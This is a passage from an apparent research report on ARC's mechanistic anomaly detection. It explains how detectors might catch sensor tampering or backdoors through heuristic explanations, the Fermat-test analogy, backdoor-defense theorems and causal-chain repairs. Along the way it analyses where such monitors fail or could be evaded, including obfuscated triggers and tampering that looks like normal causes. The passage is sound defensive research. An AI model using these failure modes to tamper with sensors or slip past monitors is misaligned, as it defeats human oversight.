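With the four reasons above, any $\varepsilon$ from 0.005 to just under 0.195 works. With 1,000 equal heuristics, $\varepsilon$ has to be below about 0.001, so tampering must account for fewer than ten nights in 10,000. If all the forms of tampering together are more common than the rarest good heuristic, no value of $\varepsilon$ meets both conditions. (With exactly one reason per night, $\varepsilon$ would only need to reach the largest single bad share. The stricter condition also covers nights on which several kinds of tampering combine.)

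A real predictor might have a few common heuristics and many rare ones. Suppose ten common heuristics cover 90% of nights and 200 rare ones cover the rest, with a share of 0.0005 each. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the detector flags 10% of ordinary nights. Christiano's example has a billion equally important kinds of object permanence and an $\varepsilon$ of one in a billion, so the detector can't distinguish any one kind from tampering.

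He considers such false alarms mild and manageable. He suggests either making $\varepsilon$ smaller, which requires a cleaner trusted set, or having the system propose plans whose reasons for success occur in roughly the same proportions as on the trusted set. With the second remedy, tampering would account for no more than about $\varepsilon$ of the plans, but the system would have to keep to its usual mix of methods. How mild the false alarms are depends on how fragmented the model is, and the language models that do arithmetic with many partial rules are evidence that fragmentation can be considerable.

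### When several heuristics share the work

Those arithmetic rules work together on each sum, however, and this overlap helps by keeping the score high. Suppose again that there are 1,000 heuristics with equal shares, but that tonight's forecast draws equally on 100 of them, so each explains 1% of the result. The detector may still leave out only ten, so the score is 0.9, and an alarm set to go off below 0.5 would not go off. If the forecast drew equally on 20 heuristics, the score would be 0.5, and with ten or fewer it would be zero.

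What matters is how much more a heuristic explains tonight than it does on average. Suppose the explanation fully covers tonight's result, and no heuristic explains a fraction of it more than $R$ times its usual share. Leaving out heuristics with a total share of $\varepsilon$ then removes at most $R\varepsilon$, so

$$\text{score}(x)\ge 1-R\varepsilon.$$

With 100 heuristics at work, $R$ is $0.01/0.001=10$ and the score is at least 0.9. With only one, $R$ is 1,000 and the bound is useless.

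Overlap also makes scores harder to interpret. A score of 0.9 could come from a harmless night or from a night when tampering explains a tenth of why everything looks fine, which might be enough to hide a theft.

The method therefore allows a model to have many reasons for one behaviour and doesn't require a shared internal variable behind them. But if each input relies on only a few of many small heuristics, people must either accept more false alarms or guarantee a cleaner trusted set.

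At the extreme, they would guarantee that the trusted set contains no bad reasons, and would set $\varepsilon$ to zero. Xu described roughly this kind of detector in his interview with Filan. It lists every mechanism that occurred on the trusted set and flags any input that uses another one. People inspect each flagged case and add its mechanism to the list if it is harmless. Xu estimated that with a million trusted examples, drawn from the same distribution as later inputs, the false-alarm rate would be around one in a million, because anything much more common would already have appeared. This is right for any single mechanism, but many rare mechanisms together can produce a much higher rate. If a model had a million equally common heuristics, about 37% of them would by chance be missing from a million trusted examples, so the detector would at first flag about 37% of ordinary inputs.

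### Terms in a sum

The threshold protects ordinary nights only because leaving out a mechanism also weakens the explanation of other nights. If the detector leaves out the guard routine tonight, it also loses its explanation of the 3,000 trusted nights with guards. The Alignment Research Center therefore wants choosing a sub-explanation to be "more like picking out terms from a sum" than like training a classifier that can sort individual cases arbitrarily. Such a classifier could accept all 10,000 trusted nights and reject only tonight. If it counted as a sub-explanation, it would be plausibly good yet explain nothing about tonight, so every score would be zero.

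Cumulant propagation provides terms of the right kind, because removing a covariance from its list changes the estimate for every input that depends on that covariance. But such terms differ from arbitrary sorting only in degree. As the number of heuristics grows, each one covers fewer nights, so leaving one out comes closer to rejecting a particular night. If the model had memorized its answers, each heuristic would cover exactly one night, and leaving out heuristics would be the same as sorting nights arbitrarily.

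A theorem about backdoors shows a similar trade-off. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a function from some class and then receives a random input, called the trigger. The attacker must replace the function with another from the same class that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must tell which pair it is.

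With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. If a class can produce every pattern on 1,000 equally likely inputs, the attacker can change the answer on the trigger alone, which affects only a thousandth of the inputs.

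Christiano and colleagues also found a fast defence for decision trees, which compute their output by checking one input bit after another until they reach an end point, called a leaf. If all inputs are equally likely, about one in a million reaches a given leaf that is 20 checks deep. The defender rejects any input that ends at a very deep leaf, much as the anomaly detector rejects a night with a very rare reason. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most 0.1% of inputs reach leaves at least 20 checks deep, so false alarms are rare. In a tree with a million leaves, nearly all inputs could go that deep, and the same cutoff would reject almost everything. This result supports the rule only by analogy, because the game is about altered functions, not sub-explanations.

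### When reasons interact

The calculations for the vault assume that each reason makes a separate contribution, and Christiano acknowledges that real explanations won't divide so neatly. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris give several examples of parts that interact in *attributing to interactions with gcpd and gwpd*. If someone replaces one word of a long French sentence with an English word, a classifier will still identify the sentence as French, so no single word seems to matter, although replacing all of them would change the answer. Some language models also have backup components that seem to do a job only when the main ones don't.

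Suppose the predictor forecasts a diamond whenever at least one of two routines, $A$ and $B$, is active, and each is active on half of all nights, independently of the other. It then forecasts a diamond on 75% of nights. If $A$ is active, the forecast is certain, which is 0.25 above the average, and the same is true of $B$. On a night when both are active, adding the two effects to the average gives 1.25, so an interaction term has to subtract 0.25:

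$$1=\underbrace{0.75}_{\text{average}}+\underbrace{0.25}_{A}+\underbrace{0.25}_{B}-\underbrace{0.25}_{A\text{ with }B}$$

MacLeod and colleagues define such terms for functions of any number of inputs, so that the terms always add up to the output and a sub-explanation can pick from them. But some of the terms can be negative, which makes it unclear what it means to explain at least $1-\varepsilon$ of a behaviour. For example, a sub-explanation without the interaction term would account for 125% of tonight's forecast.

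*MAD Agenda*, a set of research notes by Alek Westover, discusses a related problem that Redwood Research noticed in causal scrubbing. If an explanation ignores one part that raises an output and another that lowers it, the two omissions can cancel out. Suppose three mechanisms contribute 1.0, 0.4 and −0.4 on average. A sub-explanation that leaves out the last two still accounts for the whole effect on the trusted set, even though it omits a mechanism that contributes 0.4. If only that mechanism is active on some harmless night, the detector raises a false alarm.

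A detector can't ignore interactions, because deception may depend on them. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* points out that a single neuron can't be deceptive, but that this doesn't rule out deception in a network, because deception lies in how the components interact. A useful decomposition would need pieces that are simple and can't combine to produce deception.

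In one of Xu's examples, the detector should leave out the interaction. Suppose noise makes the camera wrongly report a diamond on 3% of nights, and independently does the same to the pressure plate on 3% of nights. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, the detector can't leave out either source of noise, but it can leave out their combination, which occurs on only 0.09% of nights. If a plan tampers with both sensors at once, only that combination explains why they both report a diamond, so the detector flags the plan. However, interaction terms make fragmentation worse, because 1,000 heuristics form 499,500 pairs and the detector can also leave out any harmless pair that rarely occurs together.

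It is also unclear what should replace a mechanism the detector leaves out. In the discussion under the Alignment Research Center's post, Christiano suggests using the mechanism's average on the trusted set. If a hostile model always decided to be honest on the trusted set, a sub-explanation could replace that decision with the constant "tell the truth" and still explain the trusted set. It would no longer explain the model's behavior once the model decided to lie.

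Matolcsi raises a harder case in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) while discussing a related proposal for deleting parts of an explanation. When a system honestly protects the diamond, the explanation of its success relies on facts such as "gravity is constant", and he has no idea what the predicted picture would look like without them. If deleting gravity means fixing it at its usual value, nothing changes. If it means assuming nothing about gravity, the explanation fails on almost every trusted night, so no plausibly good sub-explanation can leave gravity out. Neither interpretation causes a false alarm under the minimum rule, but gravity's share is zero under the first and nearly 1 under the second.

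The same predictor computation can be divided into different numbers of mechanisms, and the division affects which nights the detector flags. If the flicker routine, with its share of 0.195, is described as 20 routines for 20 equally common kinds of flicker, each has a share of 0.00975, just below $\varepsilon$. The detector may then leave out any one of them, so it flags every night with flickering lights. If tampering and the flicker routine are instead counted as one mechanism with a share of 0.2, the detector can't leave out tampering, and every tampered night passes. A penalty on long explanations would discourage needless splitting, but it might also encourage merging tampering with something harmless. The rule therefore needs a separate standard for when two mechanisms are distinct. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes ARC as still trying to define one.

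## Whether two mechanisms with the same output can be told apart

Even if we agreed on how to count mechanisms, a detector would still have to work out which of them produced a given output. The threshold rule depends on $a_k(x)$, the fraction of tonight's good appearance that reason $k$ explains, so a program has to calculate this fraction in a reasonable time. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* lists checking whether an instance of a behaviour is "because of" a particular explanation as one of the three major challenges for the Center's plan.

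Sometimes the check is easy. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 when at least one of two conditions holds:

$$C(x)=A(x)\ \text{or}\ B(x)$$

We can find out why the circuit output 1 on some input by evaluating $A$ and $B$ separately. In the vault example, $A$ might be "the diamond stays in view" and $B$ "a replica takes its place". The circuit computes both before combining them, so its internal values already include the answer.

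### A primality test with two ways to pass

The Fermat primality test is harder to take apart. To test a number $n$, one picks a random smaller number $a$ and checks whether $a^n$ leaves the remainder $a$ when divided by $n$:

$$a^n\equiv a \pmod n$$

Repeated squaring makes this fast even for very large numbers. A prime always passes, while a composite number usually fails after one or two choices of $a$. A few composites, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every $a$.

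The smallest is $561=3\times11\times17$. If a prime $p$ does not divide $a$, then $a^{p-1}$ leaves the remainder 1 when divided by $p$. For the three factors of 561, $p-1$ is 2, 10 and 16, and all of these divide 560:

$$560=280\times2=56\times10=35\times16$$

So if $a$ is not divisible by 3, 11 or 17, $a^{560}$ leaves the remainder 1 when divided by each of them, and $a^{561}$ leaves the same remainder as $a$. If one of these primes does divide $a$, both $a^{561}$ and $a$ leave the remainder 0 for that prime. Since 561 is the product of the three primes, $a^{561}$ and $a$ also leave the same remainder when divided by 561, so 561 passes the test.

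In general, $n$ passes for every $a$ exactly when it has no repeated prime factor and $p-1$ divides $n-1$ for each prime factor $p$. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. The number $561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$ meets it because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16.

There are 1,229 primes below 10,000 and only seven Carmichael numbers, so the test looks almost perfect on random inputs. But if someone searches for a number that passes and also has a property that is rare among primes and common among composites, the search may well return a Carmichael number. As an extreme example, the only multiple of 3 between 4 and 10,000 that passes for every $a$ is the Carmichael number 561.

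Christiano, writing for ARC in December 2022, compares passing the test to a forecast of good-looking sensor readings. Being prime corresponds to the normal cause of such readings, and being a Carmichael number to sensor tampering. A planner that searches for actions with good-looking forecasts may find one that tampers with the sensors, just as the search above finds 561.

One could object that primes and Carmichael numbers pass the test by the same mechanism, since a single condition covers both. In the discussion of the post, Christiano defends the distinction by considering how to explain the test's pass rate. A random number near a million passes about 7% of the time, and he knows of no argument for this that doesn't first establish how common primes are, so the explanation apparently can't leave out primality. But he also says that one way to resolve the problem would be to find a precise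 sense in which these two cases are not distinct but tampering is.

### Why better tests do not settle the matter

A counterexample would have two clearly distinct mechanisms and no known efficient way to tell which one produced the output on a given input. Christiano had no such example. The Fermat test came closest, but better tests can distinguish primes from Carmichael numbers.

One of them, the Rabin–Miller test, uses the fact that when $n$ is prime, only 1 and $n-1$ have squares that leave the remainder 1. It starts from $a^{n-1}$ and keeps halving the exponent. For $n=561$ and $a=2$, this gives

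$$2^{560}\equiv1,\qquad 2^{280}\equiv1,\qquad 2^{140}\equiv67 \pmod{561}.$$

The square of 67 leaves the remainder 1 when divided by 561, but 67 is neither 1 nor 560, so 561 can't be prime. Another test, a randomized version of the AKS method, checks whether $(a+X)^n$ equals $a+X^n$, ignoring multiples of $n$. When $n$ is prime, all the middle terms of the expansion disappear.

Christiano considers these tests limited evidence that distinct mechanisms can always be told apart. Number theorists found them by studying numbers, and he sees no obvious way to transform the Fermat test into either one automatically. Both are also somewhat more complex than the Fermat test, so training might produce the Fermat test but neither of the others. People themselves had the Fermat test for a long time but no robust test until the 1970s. A general method for separating mechanisms would have to rediscover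 the improvement without using any facts about numbers, which Christiano calls "a tall order".

He focuses on this example because it seems the most hopeless, and writes that solving it would make him meaningfully more optimistic about the general claim. The extra step is easier to find in other cases he considered. For example, the determinant of a matrix can be zero because the pattern of its nonzero entries forces it to be, or, much more rarely, because nonzero terms happen to cancel. To tell these apart, one fills the same pattern with new random entries and recalculates the determinant. It will still be zero if the pattern forced it to be, but will almost certainly be nonzero if the terms had merely happened to cancel.

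### Existence and construction

In the discussion under the post, Joe Benton pointed out that "being able to distinguish mechanisms" could mean either that there is an efficient algorithm that identifies which mechanism the model uses on a given input, or that there is an efficient procedure that produces such an algorithm from the model. Anomaly detection needs the procedure, because we could know that such an algorithm exists without knowing how to build it. For the Fermat test, the algorithm exists, but nobody knows a general procedure that would have produced it.

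Christiano agreed with the distinction but thought the demand for construction was too strong as stated. Someone could scramble the circuit "$A$ or $B$" so thoroughly that no efficient procedure could recover $A$ and $B$ from it. A distinguisher would still exist, since anyone with the key to the scrambling could undo it and evaluate $A$ and $B$. He therefore allows the procedure some extra information, called advice, which must be no harder to learn than the model itself. The key meets this standard, because whatever process found the scrambled circuit had to find the key too.

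For the Fermat test, the advice might be directions such as "randomize these parts of the calculation". If the directions took fewer parameters than the test itself, training could plausibly produce them at least as easily. Christiano thought that directions this short might exist, particularly for AKS, but he didn't have any. Even short directions might not be as easy to learn as the test, because one learning problem may be harder for gradient descent than another of the same size.

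Benton suspected that efficient distinguishers do not always exist. He thought nobody could align a system capable of sensor tampering unless one existed for that case, so he hoped that tampering has some special feature that researchers could use. Christiano still prioritized the general question of whether efficient distinguishers always exist. If they do, the reason might indicate how to build them, and if they don't, it should be possible to find an example of a case without one.

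ARC's later plans involve a similar comparison of difficulty. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano bets that explaining a computational phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, though he puts the odds of this at less than even.

### What a defender can detect

The most developed theorems on a related question are about the backdoor game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The defender is given either the original function with a random input or an altered function with its trigger, and has to tell which. The alteration may affect at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.

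Christiano and colleagues let the attacker know the defender's strategy and choose the distribution of inputs. The defender has a full description of the given function and can see its outputs on random inputs. A class of functions is defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some strategy gives the right verdict with at least that probability against every attacker.

Under the rules, the trigger is chosen at random, only after the attacker has committed to the original function. Otherwise the attacker could start from a function that already had an exception at the trigger and remove that exception. The original and altered functions would then look alike to the defender, who could do no better than guess.

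| Functions | Limit on the defender's computation | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any class with VC dimension $d$ | None | None | The best chance of winning is $1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)$, or ½ if that is larger |
| Any efficiently learnable class | Polynomial time | $\varepsilon$ is small enough | Defendable |
| A class built from random functions | Polynomial time | All programs can consult a shared random function | Defendable, though not efficiently learnable |
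| Decision trees with polynomially many leaves | About the time of one evaluation | Inputs are uniform and $\varepsilon$ is small enough | Defendable |
| Circuits of polynomial size | Polynomial time | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | Not defendable |

The symbol $\Theta$ omits a constant factor. If $d$ is 1,000 and the change affects one input in a million, the best defender fails on the order of once in a thousand games. The winning strategy learns many functions, each from a small sample of the given one, and takes a majority vote of their predictions on the suspicious input. Small samples will usually miss the rare inputs on which the attacker changed the answer, so the vote tends to recover the original answer.

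That strategy takes exponential time in general. An ordinary learning algorithm can replace the slow step if the class is efficiently learnable, meaning that a fast algorithm can use examples to find a function that is very probably almost correct. The result for random functions shows that a class can be defended even when it can't be learned efficiently, but the class used there is artificial. Christiano and colleagues had no natural example and left open whether shallow circuits can be defended.

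The negative result for circuits comes from the defender's limited computing time, not from a lack of information. Circuits with descriptions of $R$ bits have a VC dimension of at most $R$, and the change in the proof affects only one input in $2^n$, where $n$ is the input's length. The first row of the table therefore implies that a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. Under the cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than a coin flip.

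This rules out a general procedure for building a distinguisher from the circuit alone, but a distinguisher may still exist. Each altered circuit in the proof has one trigger, and a program that compares its input with that trigger would recognize it. The defender has no efficient way to find this program. Christiano and colleagues add that the defender could easily detect the trigger with a secret key used to make the altered circuit. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out meeting the weaker demand, which allows advice, and it supports ARC's interest in watching a model's training, where such advice might be available.

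The defences that learn a new function may not help much against a deceptive model, because a similar learning process is supposed to have made the model deceptive. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about what they call mechanistic defences, such as the one for decision trees, which look only at how the function computes its answer on the suspicious input. But they have few examples. One natural idea is to check whether any gate in a logical formula receives an unusual combination of values, but this fails. Thomas Read found a formula that differs from a simpler one on a single input, yet each of its gates receives every combination with probability at least 1/8 on random inputs. An equivalent form of the formula has a part that is almost never active except on that input. So whether a mechanism looks unusual can depend on how the function is written.

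The game also differs from deceptive alignment, where nothing forces the model to work with a randomly chosen trigger and the model's behaviour has to arise from its architecture and training. The theorems therefore don't establish whether trained models are defendable.

### A formal no-coincidence conjecture

Telling mechanisms apart presupposes that the behaviour has an explanation. The informal no-coincidence principle is that such an explanation exists. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states part of this principle as a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every gate can be run backwards.

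Let $C$ be a reversible circuit that takes $3n$ bits and returns $3n$ bits. It has the property $P(C)$ if no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs of this kind. If the circuit behaved like a random permutation, each would have a chance of about $2^{-n}$ of giving such an output, so the probability that none does would be roughly

$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n}.$$

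For $n=10$, the expected number of such outputs is about 1,024, and the chance of none is about $10^{-445}$. A circuit with the property presumably has some structure that explains it. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has the property because it turns the final zeros into ones.

The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time checking algorithm $V$ that takes a circuit $C$ and an advice string $\pi$ and meets two conditions:

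- For every $C$ with the property, some $\pi$ of polynomial length makes $V$ accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no $\pi$ makes $V$ accept.

If the second condition required $V$ to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every such claim has a short proof. The weaker condition lets $V$ accept a heuristic argument that is occasionally wrong. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a further assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. The evidence from examples is slight. Neyman, a researcher at ARC, reports that in experiments with small circuits generated in one particular way, the structure behind the property was obvious at a glance, but small circuits have little room for structure that is hard to see.

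The conjecture is weaker than what anomaly detection needs. It concerns a property of the whole circuit, and a checker could satisfy it without determining why the circuit gave a particular output. It also doesn't imply that there is a fast way to find $\pi$. Still, the Center says it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction, if the conjecture proved false for a substantive reason.

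The principle doesn't require a deeper reason for every coincidence either. Hilton, also at ARC, explains that 10 bits can specify any of about 1,000 possibilities, so if each should happen 1% of the time, about ten will happen by chance. An explanation of why the Fermat test usually works could likewise treat Carmichael numbers as the few coincidences one would expect. It would be adequate by this standard but would not help to recognize Carmichael numbers such as 561.

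### If mechanisms cannot be told apart

In the 2022 post, Christiano guessed there was perhaps a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. He thought that was high enough to keep working on it. He doubted the claim mainly because it would apply to every circuit, so a few failed attempts to find a counterexample are weak evidence for it.

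If no efficient computation can recognize tampering, the problem extends beyond anomaly detection. No loss function could then train an honest reporter, because gradient descent can't find an algorithm that doesn't exist. Studying the network's insides would fail for the same reason. Christiano concludes that any approach meant to work at every scale would have to use some further property of tampering, and he suggests three possibilities.

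People could make tampering harder than doing the task properly by installing many redundant sensors and constantly trying to fool them. AI systems could help. The sensors wouldn't have to detect every theft, as long as people could judge, by a very cautious standard, whether a record might be the result of tampering. But if a "sensor reading" is whatever ends up in a data centre, a successful takeover could rewrite the record. Christiano also finds it frightening to rely on a balance of physical power against systems that would tamper if they could.

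A less demanding version would only make sensors hard to fool by accident. The system that proposes actions would then tamper only if it aimed to, and perhaps one could detect that aim even though the predictor doesn't separate the two cases. But a proposer might also find plans that succeed without distinguishing why they succeed. Still, Christiano could not easily turn the primality example into a counterexample to this version, which suggests to him that it may be a different problem.

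The last possibility is to assume that the AI "knows what's going on". Researchers would define knowledge, build methods that catch any tampering the AI knows about, and check separately that it understands its situation well enough for the assumption to hold. This would give up the main advantage of anomaly detection, which is that researchers don't have to decide what a model believes.

### Whether the Fermat test knows anything

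One reader of the post objected that the Fermat example shows a lack of capability, not hidden knowledge. The reader argued that a system can't learn to tell primes from Carmichael numbers without data that separates them, just as it couldn't learn about a form of sensor interference that had never left a trace, and that the remedy would be better data. The reader also asked how an AI that does the tampering itself could use a method it doesn't know about.

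Christiano replied that the AI can predict that a Carmichael number will pass, because it runs the test. It can therefore try many numbers until one passes, or many actions until one leads to a forecast that looks good. He wasn't worried about interference that the AI can't predict, since a search couldn't select for it. The danger arises when the rules that predict ordinary observations also predict the results of tampering.

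I think it's true, as the objection says, that such a system wouldn't be hiding anything, but that doesn't make the system safer. People would still have built an AI that takes, in the ARC post's words, "creative and competent actions that disempower humanity". Christiano warns against using a vague idea of knowledge to classify such failures as somebody else's problem.

The example creates a problem for the idea of asking a model what it knows. The Fermat test raises $a$ to a power and compares the remainder with $a$. It follows the same steps for 561, which is composite, as for 563, which is prime, so a reporter attached to it would have no variable for primality to translate. It is unclear what it would mean to say that the test knows 561 is composite, or that it mistakenly believes 561 is prime.

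However, some ways of calculating the power also produce evidence that 561 is composite. One common method reads the binary digits of 561 from left to right and calculates $a^{140}$, $a^{280}$ and $a^{560}$ on the way to $a^{561}$. With $a=2$, the remainders include 67 followed by 1, which the Rabin–Miller test uses to show that 561 is composite. If the program reads the digits from right to left, it calculates other powers, and for $a=2$ this evidence never appears.

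A detector that compared intermediate values on trusted primes might find that whenever squaring produces 1, the number squared was 1 or $n-1$, and flag 561 for breaking the pattern. It would have to pick this relation out of many others, but it wouldn't need any number theory. The Fermat test itself doesn't use the relation, so anomaly detection doesn't always require the inspected program to have knowledge of the difference between the cases, as long as the difference leaves some trace that an efficient program can find.

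Sensor tampering may leave more traces in a predictor's calculations than a composite number leaves in the Fermat test. Christiano suggests that cases like the Fermat test may be possible only because primality has little internal structure and is more like a raw fact. A theft has many steps, and a predictor that tracked the robber, the replica and the diamond through each step would calculate many values that differ from those on a night without a theft. If the predictor had instead learned to predict footage directly from plans, it might calculate none of these values.

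## Good outcomes reached in new ways

The steps of a theft may leave traces in a predictor's calculations, but defending the diamond also takes many steps. If the system defends it in a way that nobody used on the trusted nights, the predictor's values may look as unusual as they would during a theft.

In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post, a reader, Vaniver, argued that good outcomes reached in new ways are the typical important case. If an AI proposes a drug for a cancer that nobody has ever cured, there are no trusted examples of a cure, so we can't ask whether the drug works for the normal reason. Christiano replied that the patient should *appear* healthy on camera for the normal reason, which is that the patient is healthy, but doesn't have to *remain* healthy for the normal reason. Vaniver had half anticipated this answer, but doubted that it would extend to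 designs for a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that collects a star's energy. People have seen many healthy patients but no Dyson spheres, so Christiano's answer covers familiar outcomes reached by new means but not new outcomes.

Xu takes the same position in his interview with Filan. He wants the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason, but he accepts any reason for it being there. Filan tested this with a case where a devil appears in the vault and the AI can keep the diamond safe only by playing chess against him. Xu agreed that a chess game is probably a different mechanism from building a wall. He suggested running the detector on the predictor alone, without the part of the system that makes plans. Filan objected that in a network trained as a whole, someone would first have to find where the planning stops, which is much like the original problem of finding mechanisms. Xu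 didn't find his suggestion particularly plausible either. It might not be enough anyway, because the predictor also has to work out how the chess game will end.

### How common the false alarms would be

The Alignment Research Center illustrates the problem with three ways in which the diamond can look safe:

- **No theft:** nobody tries to steal the diamond.
- **Defence:** someone tries to steal it, and a clever defence stops them.
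- **Tampering:** the sensors show a safe diamond because someone has tampered with them.

If nobody attempted a robbery on the trusted nights, "no theft" explains why the diamond looked safe on all of them. A sub-explanation containing only this path is therefore plausibly good, but it explains nothing about a night with a robber. The detector gives that night a score of zero whether a defence protected the diamond or tampering made it look safe.

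Xu would flag any internal value that was constant during training and then changes. This would catch a model whose training ended on day 40 and that checks the date every day and turns against people on day 50. It would also flag a harmless model that was trained in 2023 and sees a 2024 date for the first time.

In a more exotic example from Matolcsi, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to carry off the diamond, and the AI shoots them down with its own swarm, so the diamond drops back into place without leaving the vault. He finds it hard to believe that any boundary would group this event with ordinary nights while still excluding sensor tampering. His former colleagues at ARC agree that a detector relying only on examples would sometimes flag harmless events like this one. But Matolcsi expects constant false alarms, even when a robber merely brings a slightly different type of drill, while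 others expect them only in more outlandish cases. He isn't sure this disagreement means much, because nobody has an algorithm whose false alarms one could count.

Xu supports the more hopeful view by arguing that every input is new in some detail, yet models usually handle new inputs by applying general routines. A model that has learned to add can add larger numbers than it has seen before, and an AI journalist can report an attempted coup in much the same way as other news. Filan replied that a description general enough to cover learning a new board game might also cover waiting for a chance to seize power. The addition example is also weaker than it seems, because a language model that adds using many partial rules may well use different rules for larger numbers.

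How much harm these alarms do depends on how people respond to them. *MAD Agenda* points out that many deployment inputs will differ somewhat from training inputs, so a method that flags a large share of behaviour is unacceptable. The Alignment Research Center thinks that a detector with this flaw could still be useful. An AI could carry out plans that no human understands, as long as the diamond appears on camera through the same mechanism as before. If the worry is that a deployed model may turn against people, it may be enough to flag unfamiliar situations and supervise the model more closely in them. In the vault, though, people need to accept some plans that work through a new mechanism, and the Center proposed a fix for this.

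### Two sensors and their common cause

The Center thinks the problem has no solution with a single sensor. The robber's decision affects the diamond, which in turn affects the camera image, and "the normal reason" for the image could refer to any part of this chain. Adding a second sensor, the pressure plate, helps to pick out one part, because the causes of the two sensors' readings, traced backwards, first meet at "the diamond is safe". "No theft" and "defence" both run through this point, but tampering bypasses it.

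Let $C$ and $P$ again be 1 when the camera and the plate show a safe diamond, and 0 otherwise. In Xu's version of the example, the diamond is there on half of the trusted nights, and both sensors read 1 on exactly those nights, so the variance of their common cause gives them a covariance of 0.25. The trusted set has to include nights when the diamond is absent, because otherwise the sensors would never vary and there would be no covariance to explain.

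A covariance describes many nights, but the detector has to judge one. The Center hasn't settled how to do this. One simple way is to split the product $CP$ using the two averages, $\mu_C$ and $\mu_P$:

$$CP=\mu_C\mu_P+\mu_P(C-\mu_C)+\mu_C(P-\mu_P)+(C-\mu_C)(P-\mu_P)$$

When both sensors read 1 and both averages are 0.5, each of the four terms equals 0.25. Only the last term, which we can call the agreement term, depends on both of tonight's readings. Its average over the trusted nights is the covariance.

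The repaired detector searches for sub-explanations that still explain at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the trusted cases in which both sensors look good, and that also explain each sensor's reading separately on the new night. Among these, it picks the one that explains the least of the sensors' agreement that night. If even that one explains most of the agreement, the night passes.

The Center lists the links that such a sub-explanation would contain:

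| Link | Kept? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No theft → diamond safe | Yes | The trusted nights depend on it |
| Clever defence → diamond safe | Yes | Without it, neither reading has an explanation on a night with a defence |
| Diamond safe → camera; diamond safe → plate | Yes | The trusted nights depend on them |
| Variance of "diamond safe" → covariance of camera and plate | Yes | It explains why the sensors agree on trusted nights |
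| Tampering → camera; tampering → plate | Yes | Without them, neither reading has an explanation on a night with tampering |
| Variance of tampering → covariance of camera and plate | No | It explains almost nothing on trusted nights |

On a night with a defence, the diamond is safe for a new reason, but "diamond safe" still explains both readings and why they agree. The sub-explanation can't leave out the link to the covariance, because that link is also needed to explain the trusted nights. On a night with tampering, the sub-explanation accounts for the camera and plate readings but not for their agreement, so the detector flags it.

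Xu argues that a heuristic explanation doesn't have to include every obvious consequence of its parts, so it can leave out a rare combination of two disturbances, such as noise in both sensors in his example. He admitted that it sounds absurd to accept that the camera shows a diamond and that the plate registers one, but not that both do.

A sub-explanation can keep the link from a clever defence to a safe diamond only if the full explanation includes it. An explanation that covered only the trusted nights might leave this link out, because no defence took place on them. So the full explanation has to describe parts of the predictor that were not used on those nights.

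The Center considered the repair plausible for explanations built from covariances, but mostly set it aside until it had a better account of explanations in general. Christiano told Vaniver that he was more confident in the choice of research focus than in this strategy. Xu thought that most likely no part of anomaly detection would work, but he would be surprised if it worked for familiar situations and failed for new ones.

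### Two predictors with the same forecasts

The Center's diagram of causes contains a node for "the diamond is safe", but a trained predictor may contain nothing that corresponds to it. The comparison below is original to this report and tests how much this matters. It builds on an example from Xu's interview with Filan, in which the predictor's input includes the positions of five levers. Turning on levers 1, 2 and 3 builds a wall that stops the robber. Lever 4 makes the first sensor report a diamond, and lever 5 does the same for the second. Each lever costs \$1, so a search for the cheapest plan that looks good will select tampering with both sensors for \$2 over building the wall for \$3.

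Let $N$ be 1 if no robber comes, let $W$ be 1 if levers 1, 2 and 3 are all on, and let $L_4$ and $L_5$ be the other two levers. One predictor first works out whether the diamond is safe, stores the answer in a shared internal variable $S$, and uses it for both sensors:

$$S=N\ \text{or}\ W,\qquad C=S\ \text{or}\ L_4,\qquad P=S\ \text{or}\ L_5$$

Another predictor has no such variable. It has one routine for the camera and one for the plate, and each works from the raw input:

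$$C=N\ \text{or}\ W\ \text{or}\ L_4,\qquad P=N\ \text{or}\ W\ \text{or}\ L_5$$

Each routine checks for the wall with its own part of the network. The two predictors give the same forecasts for all 64 combinations of the levers and the robber, so no test of their outputs could tell them apart.

On the trusted nights all the levers are off. On half of them no robber comes, and on the other half a robber takes the diamond in plain view. The covariance to be explained is therefore 0.25 for both predictors. It comes from the variance of $S$ in the predictor with the shared variable. In the predictor with separate routines, it comes from the variance of $N$, because both routines check whether a robber comes.

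When a robber comes, the plan builds the wall. In the predictor with the shared variable, the wall makes $S$ equal to 1, and the link from $S$ to the covariance explains why the camera and plate forecasts agree. In the other predictor, the wall affects each forecast through a different routine. A separate link from the wall to the covariance would explain the agreement, but this link contributed nothing on the trusted nights, so the detector can drop it. If it does, the defence has the same structure as tampering, with one new cause for the camera, another for the plate, and no familiar explanation of their agreement.

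| New night | Predictor with a shared variable | Predictor with separate routines |
|---|---|---|
| No robber comes | Passes | Passes |
| Robber comes; levers 1, 2 and 3 build the wall | Passes | False alarm |
| Robber comes; levers 4 and 5 fake both readings | Flagged | Flagged |

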